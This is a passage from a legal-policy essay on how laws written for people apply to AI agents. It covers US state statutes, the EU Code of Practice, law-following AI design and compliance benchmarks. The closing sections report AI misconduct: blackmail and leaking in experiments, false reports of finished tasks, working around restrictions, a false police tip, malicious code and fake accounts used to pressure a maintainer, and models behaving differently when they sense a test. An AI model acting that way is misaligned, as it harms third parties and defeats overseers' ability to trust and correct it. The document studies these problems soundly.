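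Extortion is on the list, but the dentist's case falls far below the threshold. Both laws concern a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. To pass $1 billion, the agent would have to extort $20,000 from each of more than 50,000 people, and a court would have to treat all those emails as one incident.

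Even extortion on that scale would not itself violate either law. The clause helps define a "catastrophic risk", and the largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act gives victims no right to sue. To win, the attorney general would have to prove that a large developer had, for example, failed to report an incident or ignored its own plan.

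Whether the clause applies also depends on how closely people supervised the system. An earlier New York draft required "limited human intervention", while the final law applies to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an employee had read the threat and let the agent send it, the clause would not apply, which makes sense because prosecutors could charge the employee. It is less clear how a court should treat an employee who approves 900 messages an hour without reading them. The word "meaningful" allows the court to disregard that kind of supervision, but does not specify how much supervision is enough.

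### Rhode Island's attempt to compensate victims

Rhode Island legislators used a similar clause for a different purpose. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the proposal concerned cases where an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended". The House version, H 5224, would have required the developer of a very large model to compensate people other than the model's users, "regardless of the degree of care" the developer had taken.

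The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have required a claimant to prove that the model caused an injury through conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The claimant would also have had to prove that neither the user nor any business that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer could have escaped liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

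The bill dealt with intent more directly than any of the other texts. A court would presume that an AI system had the required state of mind if a natural person who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence, but could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

The dentist could easily satisfy that test, because a person who sent her that email would have meant to frighten her into paying. No standard of care for traders in web addresses permits blackmail, so the developer's defence would fail. But two details of the bill could defeat her claim. The bill covered both crimes and civil wrongs, but the presumption applied only to civil wrongs, so she would do better to sue for something like deliberately causing emotional distress than to rely on the crime of extortion. Her injury also had to be of a kind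 that counts in an ordinary negligence claim, and courts might refuse to count money she had paid.

The dentist could also lose her case against the developer if the firm could reasonably have anticipated the threat, because the bill would not hold the developer liable. She would then have to sue the firm, which might show that it had taken sensible precautions. As agents' misconduct became better known, users could anticipate more of it, and developers would be liable for less.

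FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) records that a committee held the bill for further study in February 2025. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) is a new version, H 8052. It fixed a problem in the earlier bill by making the developer's liability depend on whether the user had been negligent, so the developer would pay when the user had taken reasonable care. It also dropped the condition about the kind of injury and let users sue. But it made meeting the human standard of care an "absolute defense" to liability, including liability under the common law and existing statutes. Although the bill was meant to help injured people, a patient with a good product liability claim against a developer could therefore lose that claim.

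TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the new version. Its *HB 8052* (2026) objects that AI systems have no intent and that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. The second objection is weak, because a developer that has to pay for each act of extortion saves money by preventing it. The first is stronger, but the presumption requires jurors to decide what a person would have intended, not whether the model has a mind. That decision is easy for a blackmail email and much harder for a trading program that cancels most of its bids.

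TechNet makes a better point about models that developers give away. The bill defines a developer as anyone who trains a model, including a researcher who publishes one for free and cannot control or charge for what strangers do with it. A company that sells access to its model can cut off a dangerous customer and raise its price to cover claims, so a legislator could reasonably treat the company and the researcher differently.

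### Taking away the excuse

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) uses the case to explain why California should rule out the argument in advance, although the committee found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument.

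The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Business groups feared that this would also keep out evidence about what really happened, and in September 2025 senators amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

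AB 316 would help the dentist less than it seems to. The firm could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but she would still have to prove every element of her claim. If she sued for negligence, the firm could argue that nobody could have foreseen the threat, which is hard to distinguish from the forbidden argument. If she sued for an intentional wrong, she would have to prove someone's intent, and the statute doesn't attribute intent to anyone.

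The part about shared fault also has an awkward phrase, which allows evidence about "any other person or entity". Air Canada called its chatbot an entity, and a lawyer could make the same argument in California. A court should reject it, since accepting it would let defendants use the forbidden excuse to reduce damages. The drafters could have prevented the argument by adding "other than the artificial intelligence".

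Utah has a similar rule for consumer protection. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made an unlawful statement or "undertook the violative act". This works well because consumer statutes already forbid businesses to mislead customers, so the rule only has to prevent a business from blaming its chatbot. It would not help the dentist, because extortion is not one of the consumer offences the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces.

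Utah's criminal law comes closer. The Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) allows a court to convict anyone who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit an offence. A prosecutor would have a strong case against a gang that told an agent to extort money. The firm told its agent only to make money, so its guilt depends on whether "intentionally" also applies to "otherwise causes". If it doesn't, the firm could be guilty of an extortion it never imagined. To avoid that result, a court would probably require intent for both and acquit the firm.

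A separate Utah law, *S.B. 131* (2024), lets a sentencing judge treat the knowing use of AI to commit a crime as an aggravating factor. That makes sense for the gang, since software lets a few criminals threaten many people, but it applies only after a conviction.

### Forbidding the company to offer the service

A legislature can avoid questions about a machine's conduct by forbidding companies to put the machine on the market, as Illinois did for AI therapy. The state then has to prove only that a company offered the service, so it can act before anyone is harmed and without deciding what the software intended.

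This works for services that companies advertise, such as therapy. It doesn't work for blackmail, because no company advertises an agent for that. The firm bought a general business tool, and banning all such tools would be absurd. A legislature could forbid companies to supply agents that email strangers without a human's approval. That would probably have protected the dentist, but it would also stop an agent from asking plumbers for quotes without approval.

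Legislators have tried to solve this by banning a level of risk instead of a kind of service. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar ban in the version of the act that New York passed in June 2025. To enforce either ban, a state would have had to prove how dangerous the model was and that releasing it was unreasonable. One extortion for $20,000 would be evidence of a dangerous tendency, but it would fall far short of proving a risk of mass casualties.

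Neither ban survived. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer that honestly publishes a poor plan and follows it may comply with both. Disclosure spares officials from deciding what risk is reasonable before anyone knows much about a new model. But it leaves that decision to the developer, which has the most to gain from a release.

### Making developers look for lawlessness

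Independent experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Drafts of its safety chapter listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that could create large-scale risks, and the final version kept it. The law firm BCLP notes that the appendix lists lawlessness with misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and discriminatory bias as sources of risk that developers should consider.

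The code describes lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. Like the American clauses, it compares the model with a human, but it concerns how the model tends to behave, not whether it committed a particular crime. A developer that found its model making threats in one test out of a hundred would have something to report even if no prosecutor could prove extortion. The reference to legally protected interests also covers people whom a model harms in ways that no human duty quite fits.

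The code would not give the dentist a right to sue anyone. A regulator concerned about her case would have to show that the developer had failed to assess or manage a risk on a much larger scale, such as a tendency to blackmail across millions of conversations. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that developers may choose other ways to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could not begin enforcing the act's rules for these models until August 2026, a year after they took effect.

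Still, this is the only one of the five techniques aimed directly at the tendency that led to the threat. If the developer had found and corrected that tendency before releasing the model, the dentist would not have received the email. Compensation matters most when this kind of testing fails, so a legislature has good reason to require both.

### Faults that recur

Like the fictive approach generally, an "if committed by a human" clause misses acts that no human can perform, such as an agent copying itself. California and New York dealt with this by naming some acts directly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But drafters can name only the acts they have thought of.

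The comparison with a human also raises unsettled questions about a machine's intent. Even the meaning of "conduct" is uncertain, because the Model Penal Code defines it to include the accompanying state of mind. If "conduct" in SB 53 has that meaning, someone must prove what the agent intended. If it means only the outward act, a judge must imagine a human doing the same thing and then guess why the human did it. Rhode Island's presumption gives the judge a method. A drafter who uses the clause for anything more serious than a reporting duty should include a similar presumption.

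A broad definition can cover harmless devices. California, New York and Rhode Island define AI in nearly the same words, as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A spam filter fits that description, and so may a thermostat that learns when people get home. The breadth hardly matters in AB 316, which only removes a bad defense. It matters much more in H 8052, which would make anyone who trains such a system strictly liable for some of the injuries it causes. Drafters need to limit the definition more carefully when a law imposes a heavier duty.

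But narrow definitions go out of date. H 5224 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper, so a model that costs $150 million to train one year might cost $75 million a few years later and fall outside the bill, even though it could extort money just as well. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the number of calculations, but it would have kept the $100 million minimum and raised it with inflation.

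SB 53 dropped the cost requirement but kept the one based on the number of calculations. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on the advice, and the review does not cover the list of crimes.

Utah's criminal provision borrows a definition of generative AI that suits a law about customer service chatbots but works poorly in a law about crime. The Utah Code (2024) included the original rule against blaming generative AI, and the legislature replaced that section about a year later. The current definition covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer", so a defence lawyer could argue that an agent built to trade web addresses is not generative AI.

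### A checklist for the drafter

1. Decide whether the rule should prevent the harm, punish someone or compensate the victim, and add a second rule if one cannot do all that is needed.
2. Name the person or company that owes the duty, and state whether a victim can sue.
3. If the rule requires intent or knowledge, specify whose it is and how a court should infer it.
4. If the rule compares the machine to a human, list separately any dangerous acts that a human could not do.
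5. Try the definition on a spam filter and on a cheaper model with the same abilities, and check which other statutes borrow it.
6. State that existing claims survive, as the RAISE Act does, unless the legislature has openly decided to abolish them.
7. Work through a small case as well as a catastrophe, since most victims will have lost far less than $1 billion.

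## Designing and testing an AI agent that follows laws written for people

A company can build an agent that obeys the law before a legislature decides whether the law binds software. Cullen O'Keefe outlined this idea in 2022 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. In 2025, *Law-Following AI* turned it into a proposal for legislation.

Law-following agents are loyal to their principals, but only within the law. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but obey the law only when doing so serves their principals. Henchmen can still be careful about breaking the law. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could hurt him far more than a late delivery, and a henchman would obey traffic laws for the same reason.

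In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart later described the "internal point of view" of people who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct. *Law-Following AI* argues that designers can build an agent that behaves as a person with this point of view would, whether or not the software accepts rules in Hart's sense.

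Some customers will prefer agents that break the law for them, because every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to someone who would profit from breaking the law. The article therefore proposes that legislators require law-following design where the stakes are highest. A government agency, for example, might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. American company law is a rough precedent, since directors who intentionally cause their company to break the law breach their duty to the company itself.

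### Choosing the laws

Designers must make several choices before an agent can follow the law, and an invented case shows how those choices interact. A firm that makes gravestones tells its agent to read the death notices every morning and write to the families with an offer. State law bars any individual from approaching a bereaved family to sell anything within 30 days of a death, and it defines "individual" as a human being.

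The designer must first choose which laws the agent will follow. *Law-Following AI* does not settle this, but considers the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) much more important than rules about jaywalking. It also accepts that obeying every law may be too burdensome. An agent that followed only the most serious laws would ignore the gravestone rule and write to the families. It might be better to choose laws by whom they protect. The families have no say in the agent's instructions, so a rule that protects them belongs on the list even though the penalty is small.

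The designer also has to decide which place's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the user or the people affected are. For the gravestone firm, the family's home state is the most sensible choice, because its law exists to protect the family. If the firm could choose, it would have an incentive to run its agent from whichever state had the weakest rules. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents regularly updated databases of local law and testing whether the agents pick the right jurisdiction.

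### Reading "individual" when the reader is software

Read literally, the statute does not apply to the agent. But the sales manager is an individual, and a court might hold that she approaches a family when she has an agent do it, just as Packin was still driving when he let cruise control manage his speed. So even an agent that reads statutes literally has a reason to hesitate, to protect her.

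Under the fictive approach, the agent asks whether a human who sent the letter would break the law. A salesman would, so the agent refuses. This test is easy to apply, but it carries over rules that make no sense for machines, such as compulsory rest breaks for lorry drivers. To avoid that, the agent has to consider the rule's purpose, and the gravestone law could have at least three.

If the law is meant to protect grieving people from pressure to buy, the agent should consider both what its letter says and how many letters the family will receive. It should refuse to send an emotional appeal with a discount that ends on Friday. It might send a plain price list, unless the family is likely to get forty others from other firms' agents the same morning.

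If the law is meant to show respect for the dead, a gentler letter does not help, because the firm is still treating a death as a sales opportunity. Having software search the death notices may be even more insulting than sending a salesman. On this reading, the agent should send nothing for 30 days.

The legislators might instead have feared that people who make a living by selling to the recently bereaved become callous towards others. This is an indirect-duty reason, and it largely ceases to apply when no salesperson does the work. The agent could then send the full offer, although the firm would need to consider the effect on employees who answer the families' replies.

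The agent can look for a statute's real purpose in its preamble, committee reports and earlier cases, but it will often find more than one. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent should read statutes literally or purposively, but don't settle the question. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to refrain from an act if either the text or a well-supported purpose covers it. An agent working for a gravestone firm should not be free to pick whichever purpose lets it sell gravestones. The compromise would still let driving software skip the rest breaks.

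### Predicting a court or reasoning from the text

If the agent finds evidence for all three purposes, it could predict what a court would decide or work out the best reading itself.

Predicting how a court would rule ties the agent to an institution that people already accept as the judge of what the law means. But *Law-Following AI* points out that the agent must ignore its own power to corrupt the result. A prediction that the firm would win because the agent could hide the emails, bribe a juror or obtain a pardon isn't evidence that the letters are legal. American federal judges face a milder version of this problem when they must predict how a state's highest court would rule. They may study its past decisions, but they may not base the prediction on the deciding judge taking bribes.

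Prediction also fails where no court is likely to rule, as with many of the legal limits on a president. It gives little guidance on the gravestone law. Judges in the laundry cases reached opposite results on the same words, so a well-calibrated agent might put the chance that the letters are illegal at 60 per cent and have no basis for a more certain estimate.

An agent that reasons from the text of a law does not need a court, but it may reach eccentric conclusions. A lawyer with a strange theory misleads a few clients, whereas a popular model could act on the same theory in thousands of firms at once. If agents defer to courts instead, a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every agent overnight. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending disputes about the law governing agents to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

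The two methods work better together. The agent can predict the ruling and set out the argument for it step by step, so a lawyer can find any weak step. O'Keefe and colleagues describe software that already does this with diagrams of legal arguments, for example about trade secrets or who owns a wild animal. An explanation also helps a family that wants to challenge what the agent did.

### Deciding how sure to be, and when to ask

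An agent that refused every act that might be illegal would be useless, because almost any act might be. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to send a letter. Let *p* be the probability that the letter is illegal, *C* the harm of wrongly refusing to send it, and *H* the harm of wrongly sending it. Refusing is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose each letter earns the firm $20 on average, and an unlawful one causes a family distress that the designer values at $180. The threshold is 20/(20 + 180), or 0.1. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that this letter is unlawful, so it refuses.

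A henchman would factor in the chance of getting caught. If the fine is $1,000 and the state catches one unlawful letter in a hundred, the expected fine is 0.6 × 0.01 × $1,000, or $6. That is less than $20, so the henchman sends the letter. The law-following agent ignores the chance of getting caught, so finding a better way to hide the letters would not change its decision.

Under this formula, a large enough profit could justify almost any crime. If a letter earned $2,000, for example, the threshold would rise to about 0.92 and the agent would send it. For serious offences, the designer should therefore fix the threshold in advance, whatever the principal stands to gain. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees as an alternative to probabilities, but these work better for rules that a computer can check exactly, such as a spending limit, than for a rule about approaching the bereaved.

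The evidence the agent uses to estimate *p* can also create legal problems. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crime than women. It might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could break discrimination law even if the statistics were accurate.

Asking a human makes most sense when the agent is unsure and waiting would do little harm. Here the agent is unsure, and few families need a gravestone within the month. In O'Keefe's 2022 posts, the agent refers doubtful cases to a separate legal adviser, human or automated. *Law-Following AI* also expects agents to consult lawyers in some hard cases, but warns that doing so for every legal question would make them much less efficient.

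The firm's lawyer is a better person for the agent to ask than the sales manager, who wants the letters sent. If the manager disagrees with the lawyer, the agent can still decline and leave the manager to write to the families herself, in which case the statute plainly covers her.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that make leading models have also written rules for them about illegal conduct, though in much less detail. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training, included a principle favoring the response least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". *Law-Following AI* reports that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, required them to "[c]omply with applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions directly.

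The word "applicable" raises the Law-Grounding Problem, since no law yet applies to the software itself. OpenAI presumably means the laws that would apply to a person, or to the company and its users, and could clarify this in one sentence. Under later versions of the Model Spec, models should also not act as law enforcers, for instance by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. An agent following that rule could refuse to write to the bereaved but should not report its employer to the state.

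The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on judgment. It includes the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, and asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and doing only what it has permission to do. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to take clearly illegal actions against their users. Claude should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if no law requires it to refuse. Anthropic's reason resembles the worry that AI could replace soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order.

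This approach can work even when a law is bad or missing. But it is harder to test, because reasonable people could disagree about how Claude should weigh the law against its other values.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement is useful because an agent with a sales target will otherwise have a reason to look for a way around the 30 days. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

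### Rules that nobody meant to enforce perfectly

Many laws are tolerable partly because people sometimes break them. Drivers who approve of speed limits still resent a camera that catches them every time they go slightly over. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on what would happen if automated monitoring checked the whole internet for breaches of European data protection law. Rules that regulators rarely enforce would begin to restrict people in practice, perhaps much more than legislators intended. Millions of agents that strictly obeyed every rule could have a similar effect.

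Some disobedience also helps improve the law. People helped end segregation laws by openly breaking them, which an agent that always obeyed the law would not have done.

Supporters reply that law-following need not mean perfect obedience. *Law-Following AI* would allow agents to take some legal risks, at least under some laws, and accepts that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Another answer is that an agent that declines to do something restrains only itself, whereas a speed camera punishes the driver. A protester whose agent will not organise an unlawful march can still organise the march without it. This answer will weaken as people depend on agents for more of what they do.

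Someone also has to choose which breaches to allow. If a developer decides that its delivery agents may double-park for two minutes, it has in effect amended the parking law for every city where they work. A city council could set that tolerance itself and publish it, which would be fairer to the people stuck behind the van. The objection has little force for laws against violence, fraud and extortion, since hardly anyone thinks society benefits from tolerating a certain amount of these crimes.

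### Lawful acts that do harm in large numbers

An agent can also obey every law and still do a lot of damage. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a start-up whose founder has a team of agents research the market, design the product and pitch to investors. The agents must obey the law, but they may also use it, by making contracts and perhaps by suing a supplier that fails to deliver.

Limits on human time keep the number of lawsuits in check, as they do with complaints to a council. Suppose the start-up's agents find 10,000 customers who each broke a minor term of a contract, and threaten each with a valid claim for $80. Many would pay to avoid the trouble, and every claim might be lawful.

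Agents may also help to make the law, and *Superintelligence and Law* suggests that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as a result. An agent that is not allowed to break a rule might still have reason to persuade a legislature to repeal it. Lobbying is legal, and an agent that never tires and can write a different letter to every voter could be very effective at it.

These cases show that legality is not enough, which supporters do not dispute. Kolt and colleagues call legality a "lower bound", to be combined with other methods of making AI safe. The start-up's agents would need a further instruction not to use the courts in ways that the law tolerates only because humans are seldom able to use them that way. Legislators could raise filing fees for bulk claims, but they will usually act after the first 10,000 customers have paid.

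### Whether training can produce obedience

Hernandez Delgado's technical doubts apply to both the letter and the spirit of the law. An agent trained on the letter of the law may learn to find the nearest act the words do not forbid. The gravestone agent could wait 30 days and one minute, or have the letters come from a "bereavement information service" that sells nothing but recommends one firm.

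Training the agent on the spirit of the law avoids this, but the agent must then work out what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that the law was supposed to avoid. The three purposes of the gravestone law suggest that this is partly true, but the problem is smaller than choosing values from nothing. The agent can work from the text, the legislative record and earlier judgments, and a court can settle the question in a way that binds everyone, while no comparable body can settle a disagreement about morality.

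The harder objection is that an agent may learn to appear lawful only while someone is watching. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Training could then teach an agent to recognise inspectors without teaching it to obey the law. This objection applies to training a model on any set of values, so it doesn't favour another set over the law, but it is a reason not to rely on training alone. Hernandez Delgado proposes monitoring agents after release and restricting what they can do.

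*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system outside the model check each act before the agent takes it, comparing the act with the agent's permissions and the law in force at that moment. A register would tie each agent to an identified person or company. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority if something went wrong.

An outside check would be harder for the agent to fool, and its operators could update it the day a law changed without retraining the model. The check would still have to interpret the law, including whether "individual" covers software. It also works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

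### Knowing the law and obeying it

An agent must understand laws to follow them, and a few years ago understanding looked like the main obstacle. *Law-Following AI* reports that on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied a given rule correctly to the facts 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled the rule correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Models have improved quickly since then. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests a more specialised skill by comparing models' and legal experts' assessments of whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act.

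A high exam score does not show whether a model will break the law to finish a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this "knowing–doing gap" in relation to morality. It describes an experiment in which researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them goals that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors, though most of these models could probably have explained that blackmail is a crime.

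*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured agents' conduct directly. The researchers wrote 60 innocent requests from organisations in the EU and expanded them to 600 by varying the wording. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers scored the agent by checking the values it entered into its software tools against a list based on EU law.

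They tested seven models, running each request ten times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of the runs and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better, since the smallest of the three Qwen models scored 52.7 per cent and the largest 45.1 per cent. The margins of error were about nine points either way, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

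The scores may also be too harsh. The researchers discarded any run in which the model did not use the necessary tool, so a model that stopped to ask a question got no credit for it. In the worst category, only about 30 per cent of runs counted.

When Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU law and told it to comply, its score barely changed. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent will follow a statute just because the statute is in its instructions.

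*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared 11 models, acting as agents, with 176 people who had no legal training. Both groups had to choose a photograph for a website, a piece of merchandise or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 available photographs were free to use and half were under copyright, and they were matched so that neither kind looked better. To find out whether a photograph was under copyright, an agent had to open a file containing the copyright notice.

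Each task came in four versions. One did not mention copyright, one asked the agent to respect it, one was urgent, and one was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences. The table gives the percentage of website tasks in which the person or model chose a copyrighted photograph.

| | No mention | Respect copyright | Urgent | Don't worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
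| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |

An agent choosing at random would infringe in about 50 per cent of tasks, so without a reminder Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance and the other models did only somewhat better. People without a reminder did about as badly as the best models. When reminded of copyright, people almost stopped infringing, while the models improved a great deal but still infringed in at least a tenth of tasks.

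Oddly, the last column shows that telling Claude and GPT-5.2 not to worry about licences made them infringe less than saying nothing. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may prompt these models to comply. The four models with downloadable weights, including Llama-4-Scout, infringed more, as people did.

Hui and colleagues also examined 100 of the violations. In about 45 per cent, the agent never opened the file with the copyright notice. In about 25 per cent, it read the notice but lost track of it, or assumed that the user already had the rights because the photograph was in the project folder. A human employee might reasonably assume the same, so some of these violations are less blameworthy than they appear from the figures. The agent recognised the risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10 per cent of the violations.

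Most of these agents were therefore careless, not henchmen. Carelessness is no defence to copyright infringement in American law, because someone can infringe without knowing it. But it is easier to fix, because a developer could tell the agent to open the notice before using any picture, a much simpler instruction than the text of a statute. That may be why a short reminder worked in this test when the legal texts in *EU-Agent-Bench* did not.

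Both tests look at a single choice, but real work involves many steps, and a lawful-looking result can hide an unlawful step. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test that examines the whole record of what agents did in tasks where finishing the job conflicts with the rules. Testers also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week study by twenty AI researchers in which agents several times reported finishing a task when the system showed they had not.

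### Two incidents on the live internet

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which tests reached real people.

The false homicide tip was one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted it in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Applying a ban on false tips to this case does not require a subtle reading of the word "person". Avoiding wasted police time is reason enough to cover tips from a machine, whatever other purposes a legislator might have.

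In most of the cases Anthropic described, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Microsoft's draft code forbids this behaviour. The cases also suggest that developers should test how agents respond to obstacles as well as to illegal requests, since nobody had asked Claude to do anything unlawful.

The second incident was more serious. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident does not show how often the ordinary product would do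 this.

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which counts against the explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is the clearest example so far of a model that could recognise a wrong and committed it anyway, and better legal knowledge would not have helped.

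Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may reflect better behavior or, as Hernandez Delgado feared, a better ability to notice tests. To find out which, researchers would have to compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not, but a model may suspect a test without saying so.

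After its own incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects police departments and software maintainers, and it may also protect developers from lawsuits. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. But an agent may recognise a test more easily when it is cut off from the internet. Developers who test offline will therefore have to keep monitoring their agents after release, when the agents deal with real people and have less reason to think that anyone is checking.
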